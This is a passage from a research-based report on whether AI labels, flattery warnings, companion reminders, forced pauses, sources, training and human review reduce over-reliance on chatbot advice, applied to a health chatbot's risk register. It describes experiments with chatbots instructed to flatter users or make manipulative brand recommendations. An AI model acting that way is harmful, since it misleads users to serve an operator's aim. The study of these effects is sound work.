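The experiment does not justify the same reduction for the health chatbot, where halving 200 harmful acts would give 100, just low enough for band 3. The experiment measured opinions about policies, but the chatbot's wrong answers are mistakes, so the team has no instruction to mislead users that it could disclose. If the operator had told the chatbot to favour a sponsor's medicine, disclosing this might help users discount that advice, but deleting the instruction would help them more.

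### AI labels when people did not already know

If AI labels failed only because people already knew they were dealing with AI, the labels should work better on written messages, where the author is harder to identify. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and showed the rest no label.

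Without a label, 31% of people thought an AI had written the message, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. The AI label was therefore new information for most people, and 94.6% of those who saw it believed it. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, but the AI label changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% CI −1.73 to 1.96). The largest reduction within that interval is about 18% of the average shift.

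Learning that an AI had written the message may have given people no reason to reject its argument, since the quality of evidence about paying student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it. The word "expert" on the label may also have offset any distrust of AI. Gallegos and colleagues collected their data in July 2024, and people's reactions to AI may have changed since.

A longer description of what a system is may not change people's behavior much more than a short notice does. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed people videos of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In their second study, with 604 participants, people who had seen the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models. But when participants answered factual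 questions with help from a fictitious model, every group agreed with it about equally often, from 74.4% to 76.6% of the time, including the group that saw no video.

The one difference was that people who had seen the machine video agreed less often with answers that contradicted themselves (57.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% across all groups). That video explained how language models produce text, which may have made people more alert to contradictions. This caution is useful but limited, because consistent answers can also be wrong, as half of them were in this study.

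AI labels are more promising for deepfakes, which the European Commission defines as realistic AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic. Under Article 50, organisations and professionals who use AI to make deepfakes must tell viewers that they did. A label on a video that appears to show a politician taking a bribe gives viewers a direct reason to doubt that the event happened, whereas a label on a policy argument gives them no such reason to doubt the argument.

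This is a reason to expect deepfake labels to work better, but it isn't evidence that they do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their chatbot result does not carry over to social media feeds, where people may not know who or what made the content. The fact-check labels that reduced belief in false headlines are only a partial comparison, because they marked claims as false, whereas an AI label describes how someone made the content. A team would have to test whether viewers still judged the politician by what they saw.

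The AI Act's labelling duty also doesn't cover people who make deepfakes in a purely personal capacity, even if they post them on social media. Labelling only some deepfakes could make the others more convincing if viewers came to assume that unlabelled videos were real.

### Warnings that a chatbot may flatter

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested a notice about a chatbot's behaviour in a more personal setting. They asked 2,610 people to spend eight rounds with a chatbot discussing a real conflict from their own lives, such as one about excluding someone. In every group, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

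One group saw no notice, while the others saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The simplest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human". A second said that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a third added that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

The simplest banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two flattery warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morality by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations. They also made the chatbot seem less objective and made people less likely to want to use it again. But the warnings did not significantly change how far people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict.

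The title goes further than these results. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance to conclude that a banner made no meaningful difference only if the 95% confidence interval excluded improvements of *d* = 0.15 or more. An effect of that size is small. It would put the average person in the warned group ahead of about 56% of the unwarned group. These are the estimates for both outcomes, with their intervals:

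| Banner | Sense of being right (lower is better) | Intent to repair (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, not human | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| May flatter | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| May flatter, with harms | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Three of the four intervals for the flattery warnings extend past the researchers' threshold, so a small benefit remains possible by their own rule. Only the longest banner's effect on people's intent to repair the conflict passes their test.

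The contrast between trust and influence is also less clear than it looks. The longest banner lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and people's sense of being right by 0.09. These effects are almost the same size, although only the first was statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that the warnings did not have a large effect, but weaker evidence that they change people's attitudes without changing their judgement.

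The study also cannot show what share of the flattery's influence the warnings removed, because every participant talked to a flattering chatbot. If flattery had raised people's sense of being right by 0.3 standard deviations, a reduction of 0.15 would have removed half of it. Some participants may also have been in the right, and more self-doubt would not have been an improvement for them. The researchers could not tell which participants these were.

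### Information that is new and usable

One explanation for these results is that a notice works when it tells people something they didn't know and can use to judge what they are reading. Most of the experiments fit it:

| Notice | New to most people? | Useful for judging the content? | Effect on influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label on a persuasive chatbot | No | Hardly | At most about 2 points out of 12.6 |
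| AI label on a policy message | Yes | Hardly | No significant difference |
| Persuasive intent and instructions | Partly | Yes | Cut by about half |
| Warning about flattery | Unclear | Partly | Small or none |

The policy messages show that new information alone is not enough. The flattery warning is harder to explain, because "it may agree with you even when you are wrong" seems informative and useful.

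The flattery banner may be less useful than it seems because, like the notice that AI can make mistakes, it didn't show people when to be careful. It said only that the chatbot "may" agree with them when they were wrong. People who had behaved well or badly would see the same banner and get the same sympathetic replies. The persuasion card was more specific. It told people exactly which position the chatbot would push, so they knew which way to correct. The flattery banner also understated the problem, since the researchers had told the chatbot to take the user's side every time.

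Flattery is also harder to resist than a campaign. People can resist a campaign by keeping the opinion they started with, but resisting a flattering chatbot may mean accepting that they treated a friend badly, which is unpleasant even when they know the chatbot is biased.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer three other explanations. Flattery may work through feelings, such as being understood and cared for, and neither flattery warning significantly changed how strongly people felt these. People may also accept that flattery affects others but doubt that it affects them. Or a warning may give people a false sense that they understand the system, which can make them rely on it more. The researchers also cite earlier work in which flattery influenced people who knew it was insincere.

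The two experiments also displayed their notices differently. The persuasion card filled the screen for at least ten seconds before the chat, while the flattery warning was only a banner above it, so some of the difference in results may come from how many people read the notice. A fairer comparison would put the flattery warning on the same kind of card and include the chatbot's actual instruction to take the user's side. If people still came away just as sure that they were right, the explanation about new and usable information would be much weaker.

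A provider can act without waiting for that experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest making the chatbot present several perspectives, or ask questions before it validates the user.

### Reminders that a companion is not human

Lawmakers want chatbot users to be reminded repeatedly that they are talking to an AI, which most of them already know. New York requires operators of companion chatbots to tell every user at least once every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and "is unable to feel human emotion". In *Ask the expert*, an interview by Higley (2026), Celeste Campos-Castillo, who wrote an opinion article on such reminders with Linnea Laestadius, points to several studies in which people formed strong attachments to chatbots while knowing that they were not human. Reminders therefore seem unlikely to prevent attachment.

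Campos-Castillo also thinks reminders could do harm. Some people confide in chatbots because they believe chatbots, unlike humans, won't judge them. A reminder might encourage them to share more, and sharing intimate details tends to strengthen attachment. It might also distress lonely people by drawing attention to what they lack. The most serious concern is that an isolated person might become suicidal in the hope of joining the chatbot in its own reality.

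These arguments come from related research, not from a trial of reminders. The concern about suicide in particular is speculative, but the harm would be grave enough to justify looking for it. In the flattery experiment, the banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" did not make people feel significantly less understood or cared for. But they had only one conversation with a chatbot they had no attachment to, and the researchers did not measure distress.

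Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts if operators word and time them carefully, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. California's current reminder also includes a message to take a break. A teenager can follow that instruction, and it might work even if the statement that the chatbot isn't human does nothing. An operator could test the two messages separately, and would need to check for distress as well as shorter conversations.

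### Honesty as a separate reason

The case for telling people they are dealing with an AI does not depend on any of these effects. Someone who believes a nurse is answering their questions may reveal things they would not tell a company's software. Campos-Castillo notes that companion platforms lack the legal confidentiality protections that apply to therapists. Even if the advice is excellent, the operator has exploited a false belief that a one-sentence notice could have corrected.

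The experiments also mostly did not test whether people would choose to have the conversation at all. In the persuasion experiment, for example, participants had to complete two rounds of the chat before continuing the survey. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that people in a real campaign could ignore the chatbot or leave sooner. Gallegos and colleagues likewise see informed choice as one purpose of labels, which their experiment did not examine.

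Honesty is a good reason to tell people clearly at the start that a system is AI, and to tell them again if they seem to have misunderstood. It is a weaker reason to remind them every three hours, because someone who already knows is not being deceived. Honesty is also a reason to disclose what the system is for. A campaign that admits its chatbot is an AI but hides that the chatbot was instructed to change people's minds is still misleading them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of intent to be binding and open to audit, because a dishonest operator could otherwise write a reassuring but false one.

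In the health chatbot's register, the AI disclosure belongs under the risk of breaking transparency law. If the chatbot serves people in the EU, a clear notice at the start could justify a lower score for that risk, and the team can check that the notice appears. The score for the risk that users act on wrong advice stays at 16.

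## Other ways to reduce automation bias

A team can also try to reduce over-reliance on an AI by having people decide before they see its advice, making its answers easier to check, training users, or having someone review the output. In experiments, most of these measures reduced over-reliance by about as much as a one-line reminder did, or less. Some also led people to reject good advice.

### Two errors

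Automation bias causes two kinds of error: following wrong advice and missing problems that the system did not flag. For example, a parent might give a child the wrong dose because the health chatbot suggested it. Or the parent might tell the chatbot about two cold remedies and give the child both because the chatbot didn't mention that each contains paracetamol. Checking the answer against a leaflet would catch the wrong dose, but it might not catch the double dose, because nothing in the answer is false. Most experiments on AI advice measure only whether people follow wrong advice.

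The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and varies in strength with the task, the interface and people's accountability. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if correcting them took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

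They discuss mitigations such as giving users accurate expectations of a system, making them think slowly, teaching AI literacy and increasing accountability, but warn that the usefulness of these measures depends heavily on context. People often delegate work to AI because it is convenient, so a measure that makes them do the work themselves removes some of the benefit.

### When checking is worth the effort

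Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat reliance as a choice based on costs and benefits. In a simple version of this idea, checking an answer is worthwhile if

*w* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *w* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would detect the error, *L* is the loss from following a wrong answer and *c* is the cost of checking.

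For the health chatbot, *w* is 0.04. If a check detects nine errors in ten and a wrong dose would harm the parent as much as losing £100, checking is worth up to £3.60 (0.04 × 0.9 × £100). That justifies reading the packet, but it may not justify a late-night trip to a pharmacy. People who skip the check are therefore not always careless, although they may underestimate the chance of an error or the harm it could do.

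Sources and some explanations make checking easier, training can correct people's estimate of *w*, and accountability increases their loss from a missed error. A forced pause makes people stop whether or not they think a check is worthwhile.

### Forced pauses

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that prevent people from accepting advice immediately. Much of the work on using them with AI builds on a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the highest-carbohydrate ingredient. A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. The ordinary designs showed its advice and an explanation immediately, while the forcing designs required people to either make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the advice.

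When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs, a relative drop of 25%. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. The forcing designs therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

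Across all the questions, people using the forcing designs did no better, getting 57% of ingredients correct compared with 56%. Since they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right, and the averages imply a fall from 72% to about 67% in those cases. The gains and losses cancelled out because the AI was wrong so often. With the health chatbot's 4% error rate, the same pattern would cause more mistakes than it prevented, although following a wrong dose may be much worse than ignoring a right one.

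Pauses also take time. If the health chatbot made everyone wait 30 seconds, 10,000 consultations would include about 83 hours of waiting. A 25% drop in harmful acts would prevent 50 of the 200, or one for about every 100 minutes of waiting. That would be worthwhile for a serious harm, but only if users stayed. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that Buçinca's participants disliked the pauses, and quotes a researcher who says that users typically abandon consumer products that demand mental effort. A parent who leaves may ask another chatbot without a pause.

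Later experiments give mixed support. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, showed people only part of the explanation for an AI's suggestion, so they had to work out the rest. In two studies, with 264 and 210 participants, this reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but a full explanation worked better.

Forced pauses, which give people more time to think but no new information, failed on a decision much closer to medicine. In *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition*, Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing designs on 373 participants, who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with the help of biased AI recommendations. None of the designs reduced the bias, according to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026). The failure was clearest among people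 low in "need for cognition", who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing mainly helped people who do enjoy it.

Changing the form of the advice may work better. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts whether to send medical help or the police to mental health crises. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of system only flagged features of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. The health chatbot could similarly show the dosing table from the leaflet instead of telling a parent what to give. But this may also make people more likely to disregard correct advice.

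Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested adding a forced written response to a warning. Their software monitored 150 people's conversations with a chatbot for signs of manipulation, such as favouring a brand. People followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time without any help and 53.7% of the time when a warning appeared at the moment of manipulation. When the warning also asked for a written response, the rate was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either figure. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that the written response made the warning less effective, but it gives no reason to add one.

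### Explanations and sources

An explanation can help people catch an error if checking the explanation is much easier than doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes. An AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit, and for some groups it also highlighted its path. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

In their first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes, which took a long time to solve. In the smaller ones, finding the exit didn't take much more effort than following the path. When the researchers described the path in words ("left, up, right"), people relied on wrong suggestions about as much as they did with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion.

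The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because a wrong path always contained a visible mistake. A language model can give a fluent and plausible reason for a wrong dose. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations of this kind with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of a fictitious model that was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither:

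| Answer came with | Followed when wrong | Followed when right |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Both | 76.9% | 79.9% |

Explanations made people follow the model more often whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them follow more of its right answers and fewer of its wrong ones.

Most chatbots already explain their answers, however, so a team would realistically be adding sources to an existing explanation. People followed wrong answers 76.9% of the time when the explanation included sources, compared with 82.8% when it didn't, a relative drop of 7%. The same drop would reduce the health chatbot's 200 harmful acts to about 186.

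One reason for the small effect is that participants clicked on a source for only about a quarter of the answers that had any, and 189 of the 308 never clicked at all. When the model was wrong, people who clicked got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. That gap may partly reflect who chose to click. The sources were real and mostly accurate, but a chatbot that cites irrelevant or invented pages could make wrong answers more convincing.

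People also followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7% of the time) than when it was consistent (83.3%). One wrong answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap. They suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them for users.

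### Short training

Training could help people judge when an AI is likely to be wrong. Puppart and Aru (2025) tested this in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They gave some Estonian high-school students a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, while a control group read only a short general introduction. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, half of which was wrong.

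| | Control | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right advice rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The fall in over-reliance was not significant (*p* = .236), but the rise in rejected good advice was (*p* = .025). If the text had the same effects on the health chatbot's users, it would prevent about 26 harmful acts. Assuming users would follow 80% of the correct answers without the text, it would also lead them to ignore about 1,700 more correct answers, or about 65 for each harmful act prevented.

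The study analysed only 36 students, so these figures are very uncertain. A rough 95% interval for the change in over-reliance runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. The title's "does not reduce" is therefore too strong, since the text could have halved over-reliance without the study reliably detecting it. Students also spent only about four minutes on the text and didn't report learning significantly more about ChatGPT's limitations than the control group. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce over-reliance on other AI systems.

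Longer training may do more. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a two-hour workshop for 116 pupils improved their judgement of a chatbot's answers in a science task. Such a workshop is feasible for a school or clinic staff, but not for a parent asking a chatbot one question about a fever.

Training can also change which questions people intend to ask. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a short animation and a set of images on about 600 Australian adults. Both reduced people's intention to ask ChatGPT about higher-risk health problems without affecting their intention to ask about lower-risk ones. This effect is more precise than general distrust, but the researchers did not measure what people went on to ask.

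### Accountability for outcomes

People may check more carefully if they have to answer for the result. Researchers have come closest to testing this by paying people for accuracy. When Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the bonus for each correctly solved maze from 1 cent to 50 cents, over-reliance fell.

An experiment by Shaw and Nave, which Shimabukuro (2026) describes in an AI-assisted commentary, found larger effects. With payment and feedback, people followed 57.7% of the AI's faulty answers instead of 80.0%, a relative drop of 28%. In another experiment, covered in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, payment raised accuracy from 9% to 16% among people using a model that was usually wrong. People without the AI got 27% right, so even the paid participants would have done better to ignore it.

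A small payment for each right answer is only a rough substitute for professional accountability. A nurse who signs off a chatbot's answers may fear the consequences of an error, but their manager may also count how many they approve per hour. Accountability adds less for the public, because parents already have strong reasons to care whether a dose is right.

### How these measures compare with notices

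The table applies the main results to the health chatbot's 200 harmful acts. The first row is the verification reminder that Bo and colleagues tested on logic questions.

| Measure | Wrong advice followed | Harmful acts left | Extra time | Effect on good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder to verify | 56% → 44% | 157 | Little | No clear loss |
| Forced pause | 64% → 48% | 150 | 30 seconds per answer in one design | Probably a small loss |
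| Sources added to an explanation | 83% → 77% | 186 | About 13 to 23 seconds per answer | No loss |
| Short training text | 56% → 49% (may be chance) | 174 | Three or four minutes, once | Rejected nearly twice as often |

The tasks differed too much for the table to rank the measures reliably, but no measure comes close to the 95% drop the team claimed for its disclaimer. Each of the four alone would leave the likelihood in band 4. Even if the team combined the reminder, the pause and the sources, and their effects were independent, about 110 harmful acts would remain. The true figure would probably be higher because the measures would prompt some of the same people to check.

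Sources have the best record with good advice, which people followed slightly more often. General calls for distrust have a worse record. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, from the German research centre TRR 318, describes two experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

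### Clinicians using language models

Trials with language models don't yet establish how many of the models' errors clinicians catch, though their expertise may help them catch more than most chatbot users would. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group. That the physicians gained so little from a tool that outperformed them suggests under-reliance more than over-reliance.

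Newer trials are closer to real practice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested an assistant that made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient, and reports a sign of over-reliance. Such early suggestions may influence physicians before they have formed their own view, whereas other designs make them decide first. Citing other recent work, the paper also suggests that AI-literacy training may help physicians benefit more from language models.

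*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) looked for over-reliance in real clinics by comparing the notes of physicians who received a chatbot's assessment with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which the researchers consider compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's output.

The comparison isn't enough to support that conclusion. If the chatbot usually reached the same assessment as the physicians, their notes would look alike even if some physicians copied it. Over-reliance matters when the chatbot is wrong, and if such cases are rare, they would hardly affect an average over all the notes. To measure over-reliance, researchers need to know which of the chatbot's assessments were wrong and what the physicians did with them.

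An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues did this for mammograms, though not with a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists (from 82.3% to 45.5%) than among inexperienced ones (from 79.7% to 19.8%).

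### When human review deserves credit

Many registers list "a human reviews the output" as a mitigation. Human review can reduce risk more than a notice, because a reviewer who corrects an answer before it is sent protects every user who would have followed it. But reviewers also read AI output, so they are prone to automation bias too.

Suppose a nurse reads each of the health chatbot's answers before the user sees it. If the nurse caught wrong answers as often as the very experienced radiologists rated those mammograms correctly, about 109 harmful acts would remain, slightly too many for band 3. At the inexperienced radiologists' rate, it would be about 160. The real figures could be higher, because the chatbot's errors are much rarer and a nurse who has approved 50 correct answers in a row may stop reading closely.

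The nurse's catch rate is roughly the share of wrong answers the nurse has time to check, multiplied by the share of those the nurse has the skill to recognise as wrong, multiplied by the share of recognised errors the nurse has the authority to correct. If these shares are 80%, 80% and 90%, the nurse stops about 58% of the errors and about 85 harmful acts remain, which is band 3. To reach band 2, the three shares would have to average about 98%.

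*Time.* Checking a dose against a leaflet might take two minutes. A nurse with 20 seconds per answer could check only one in six, so even perfect checks would leave about 167 harmful acts. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that skilled professionals also over-rely on plausible output when they lack the time to evaluate it. In Puppart and Aru's experiment, students who took longer followed less of the wrong advice but also rejected more of the right advice.

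*Skill.* *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by 6% within three months of its introduction, so reviewers need regular practice without it. To catch omissions, as in the example of the two cold remedies, a reviewer must also see the user's question and think about what a good answer would include.

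*Authority.* The evidence is thinner here. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues argue that organisations encourage over-reliance when they treat AI as authoritative, because this signals that oversight is unnecessary. In the annotation experiment, people corrected fewer errors when corrections took more effort, which offers some indirect support. If the nurse can approve an answer with one click but needs a supervisor's permission to change it, some errors the nurse notices will still reach users.

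A register entry that mentions only "human review" lacks this information, so it deserves no more credit than an untested disclaimer. The team could test its nurse with one of the "reliance drills" that Bengio and colleagues mention. It would mix known errors into the answers the nurse reviews and count how many the nurse stops before they reach a user. If the nurse stopped 58% of them under normal working conditions, the team could lower the likelihood from 4 to 3 and the risk score from 16 to 12.

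## What industrial and medical safety require before counting on people

Chemical plants and medical device makers also rely on people to prevent harm, but they test how those people respond before counting on them. A plant usually credits a trained operator's response to a specific alarm with a tenfold reduction in risk. The health chatbot's team credited its footer with at least a twentyfold reduction without any testing.

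### Layer of protection analysis

Many plants use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which Bridges (2010), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, describes as a simplified way to estimate the risk of an accident to the nearest order of magnitude. Engineers estimate how often an initiating event happens, such as the failure of a controller. They then multiply that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failing when needed:

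accident frequency = frequency of initiating event × *P*₁ × *P*₂ × …

Suppose a controller fails once every ten years and lets a tank overfill. The operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and the relief valve sticks one time in a hundred. The tank then bursts 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. A safeguard that fails one time in ten makes the accident ten times rarer, and one that always fails makes no difference.

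The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently of the initiating event and of one another. Beedle (2020), in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, works through the example of a vessel that can burst and cause a fatal fire if it overfills. It can overfill if the automatic level controller fails or if an operator makes a mistake while controlling the level by hand during start-up.

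| | Controller fails | Operator errs at start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events per year | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Probability that the high-level alarm fails | 1 | 0.1 |
| Probability that the pressure controller fails | 1 | 0.1 |
| Probability that the relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability that someone is nearby | 0.1 | 1 |
| Fatal accidents per year | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |

The total is 0.00012 fatal accidents a year, and the company's target is 0.000001. The plant therefore needs another safeguard, an automatic pressure trip that fails no more than about once in 120 demands.

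The same alarm counts in the second column but not in the first, because it belongs to the level control loop and the fault that overfills the vessel can also silence it. This happened at the Buncefield oil depot in England, where a faulty level sensor stopped the alarm from sounding before an overflow and fire that cost about £1 billion, according to *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* (2013). If Beedle had counted the alarm in both columns, the first risk would have looked a tenth of its actual size.

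The credit in the second column is debatable too. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) does not count an operator as a safeguard against that operator's own mistake, because the cause, such as fatigue or lack of knowledge, may still be present when the alarm sounds. If the same person fills the vessel and answers the alarm, removing the credit raises the second figure to 0.0002, making it the larger of the two.

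The chatbot's footer passes part of this test because it is fixed text and appears however badly the model performs. An expression of doubt in the model's own answer is more like the alarm on the broken controller, since it may be missing when the answer is wrong but worded confidently. Users are not always independent of the error either. If a parent types the child's weight in pounds when the chatbot needs kilograms, the footer only works if the same parent catches the mistake. Giving the footer and the links beside each answer separate credit in the register may also count the same check twice.

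### Conditions for counting an operator

Independence is one of Bridges's four conditions. Operators must also be able to prevent the accident in the time available, stay in practice, and show in tests that they succeed often enough. The plant must document and audit all of this.

To meet the time condition, an operator must notice the alarm, decide what to do and finish doing it before the accident becomes unavoidable. Bridges and colleagues usually allow the response at most half of the time between the initial problem and the accident, though Bridges concedes that the half is arbitrary. They want operators who have to go out into the plant to have more than ten minutes.

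A parent usually has time to check a dose, but may not know what to check. A plant alarm identifies a particular problem, and a troubleshooting guide explains how to confirm it and what to do next. Bridges and colleagues allow no credit for a response that requires someone to diagnose a novel fault. "AI can make mistakes" leaves users with that kind of diagnosis, since they have to work out whether an answer is wrong and in what way. "Check the dose on the packet" comes much closer to the plant's standard.

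Bridges wants every operator to rehearse every response at least once a year, and assumes that anyone who doesn't will fail every time. Under that rule, the footer gets no credit for reducing risk, since nobody rehearses catching wrong doses from a chatbot.

Bridges and colleagues also offer a more gradual calculation. They start from a failure probability of 0.0008 and multiply it by factors for working conditions and by a practice factor, where *n* is the number of times a year that each operator practises or uses the response:

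practice factor = (250 / *n*)^0.6 + 0.4 × (*n* / 1000)².

With one practice a year, the factor is about 27.5 and the failure probability is about 0.022, if everything else is in order. Poor or no training multiplies that probability by ten, to 0.22, which is too high to get credit because the limit is 0.1. For someone who never practises, the formula gives no finite value. The factors are based partly on a consultancy's internal data and describe plant workers, so they can't provide a figure for chatbot users, but they do explain why plants spend so much effort on training.

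Bridges and colleagues reject some organisations' belief that a written procedure and a training programme are enough to claim the usual credit. They prefer drills. At three companies, supervisors and lead operators handed randomly chosen operators a card describing an alarm, then timed the response. The operators passed all 98 drills, taking two to seven minutes on average against limits of 10 to 30 minutes.

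These drills are good evidence, with two weaknesses. The card told operators about the alarm, so the drills did not test whether they would notice it. Bridges and colleagues also advise doubling the observed failure rate to allow for the stress of a real event, but doubling has no effect here because no drill failed. An upper limit on the true failure rate is more informative. If all the drills are comparable, 98 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3% (at 95% confidence), or 6% after doubling. For a single alarm with only ten drills, the limit is about 26% before doubling, which would not support the usual credit.

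Testing everyone is practical. Bridges describes a plant with 25 operators and 130 alarm responses, which makes 3,250 drills a year. At ten minutes each, the drills take about 22 hours per operator, or roughly 1% of their working time. The chatbot's team has no comparable data. Its logs may show that the footer appeared on every screen, but not how users responded to it.

### Why the usual credit is tenfold

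An operator who meets all four conditions normally gets a failure probability of 0.1. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from the UK's safety regulator, HSE, uses the same dividing line. An alarm and response that reduce the risk of a major accident by a factor of up to 10 already need more documentation, training, testing and management than ordinary alarms. If a plant claims a factor above 10, HSE classes the arrangement as a safety instrumented system, which has its own engineering standard. Stack and Delanoy's *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a Dow Chemical tool that tests whether a response deserves credit for a failure probability of 0.1. The tool doesn't cover whether a response deserves two such credits.

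The figure is partly a convention, but it has some basis. A 1983 handbook for nuclear plants estimated that control-room staff have a 90% chance of diagnosing a problem correctly if they have ten minutes, and a 99% chance if they have forty. Bridges reports that specialists often use a failure probability of 0.01 when operators have more than forty minutes to respond, after a much more demanding analysis. But *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* gives example calculations in which the sensors and other hardware alone fail 2.4% to 4.5% of the time, so even a perfect operator could not bring the overall failure rate down to 1%.

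Some companies give no credit for any human response, partly because error rates are hard to estimate. The alarms paper recommends less credit than usual, with a failure probability of at least 0.5 unless the plant has reviewed its alarms and shown that the system performs well, because operators who get frequent false alarms become less dependable. It also advises that an operator's response should never be the last line of defence against significant harm, but the chatbot's last line of defence is the user's response to the footer.

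Applied to the chatbot's 200 harmful acts, these failure probabilities give:

| Safeguard | Failure probability | Harmful acts left | Likelihood band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any human response, at the strictest companies | 1 | 200 | 4 |
| Reminder to verify, as measured on logic questions | 0.79 | 157 | 4 |
| Operator with an unproven alarm system | 0.5 or more | 100 or more | 3 or 4 |
| Trained operator with a specific alarm | 0.1 | 20 | 3 |
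| The chatbot's footer, as the team scored it | 0.05 or less | 10 or fewer | 2 |

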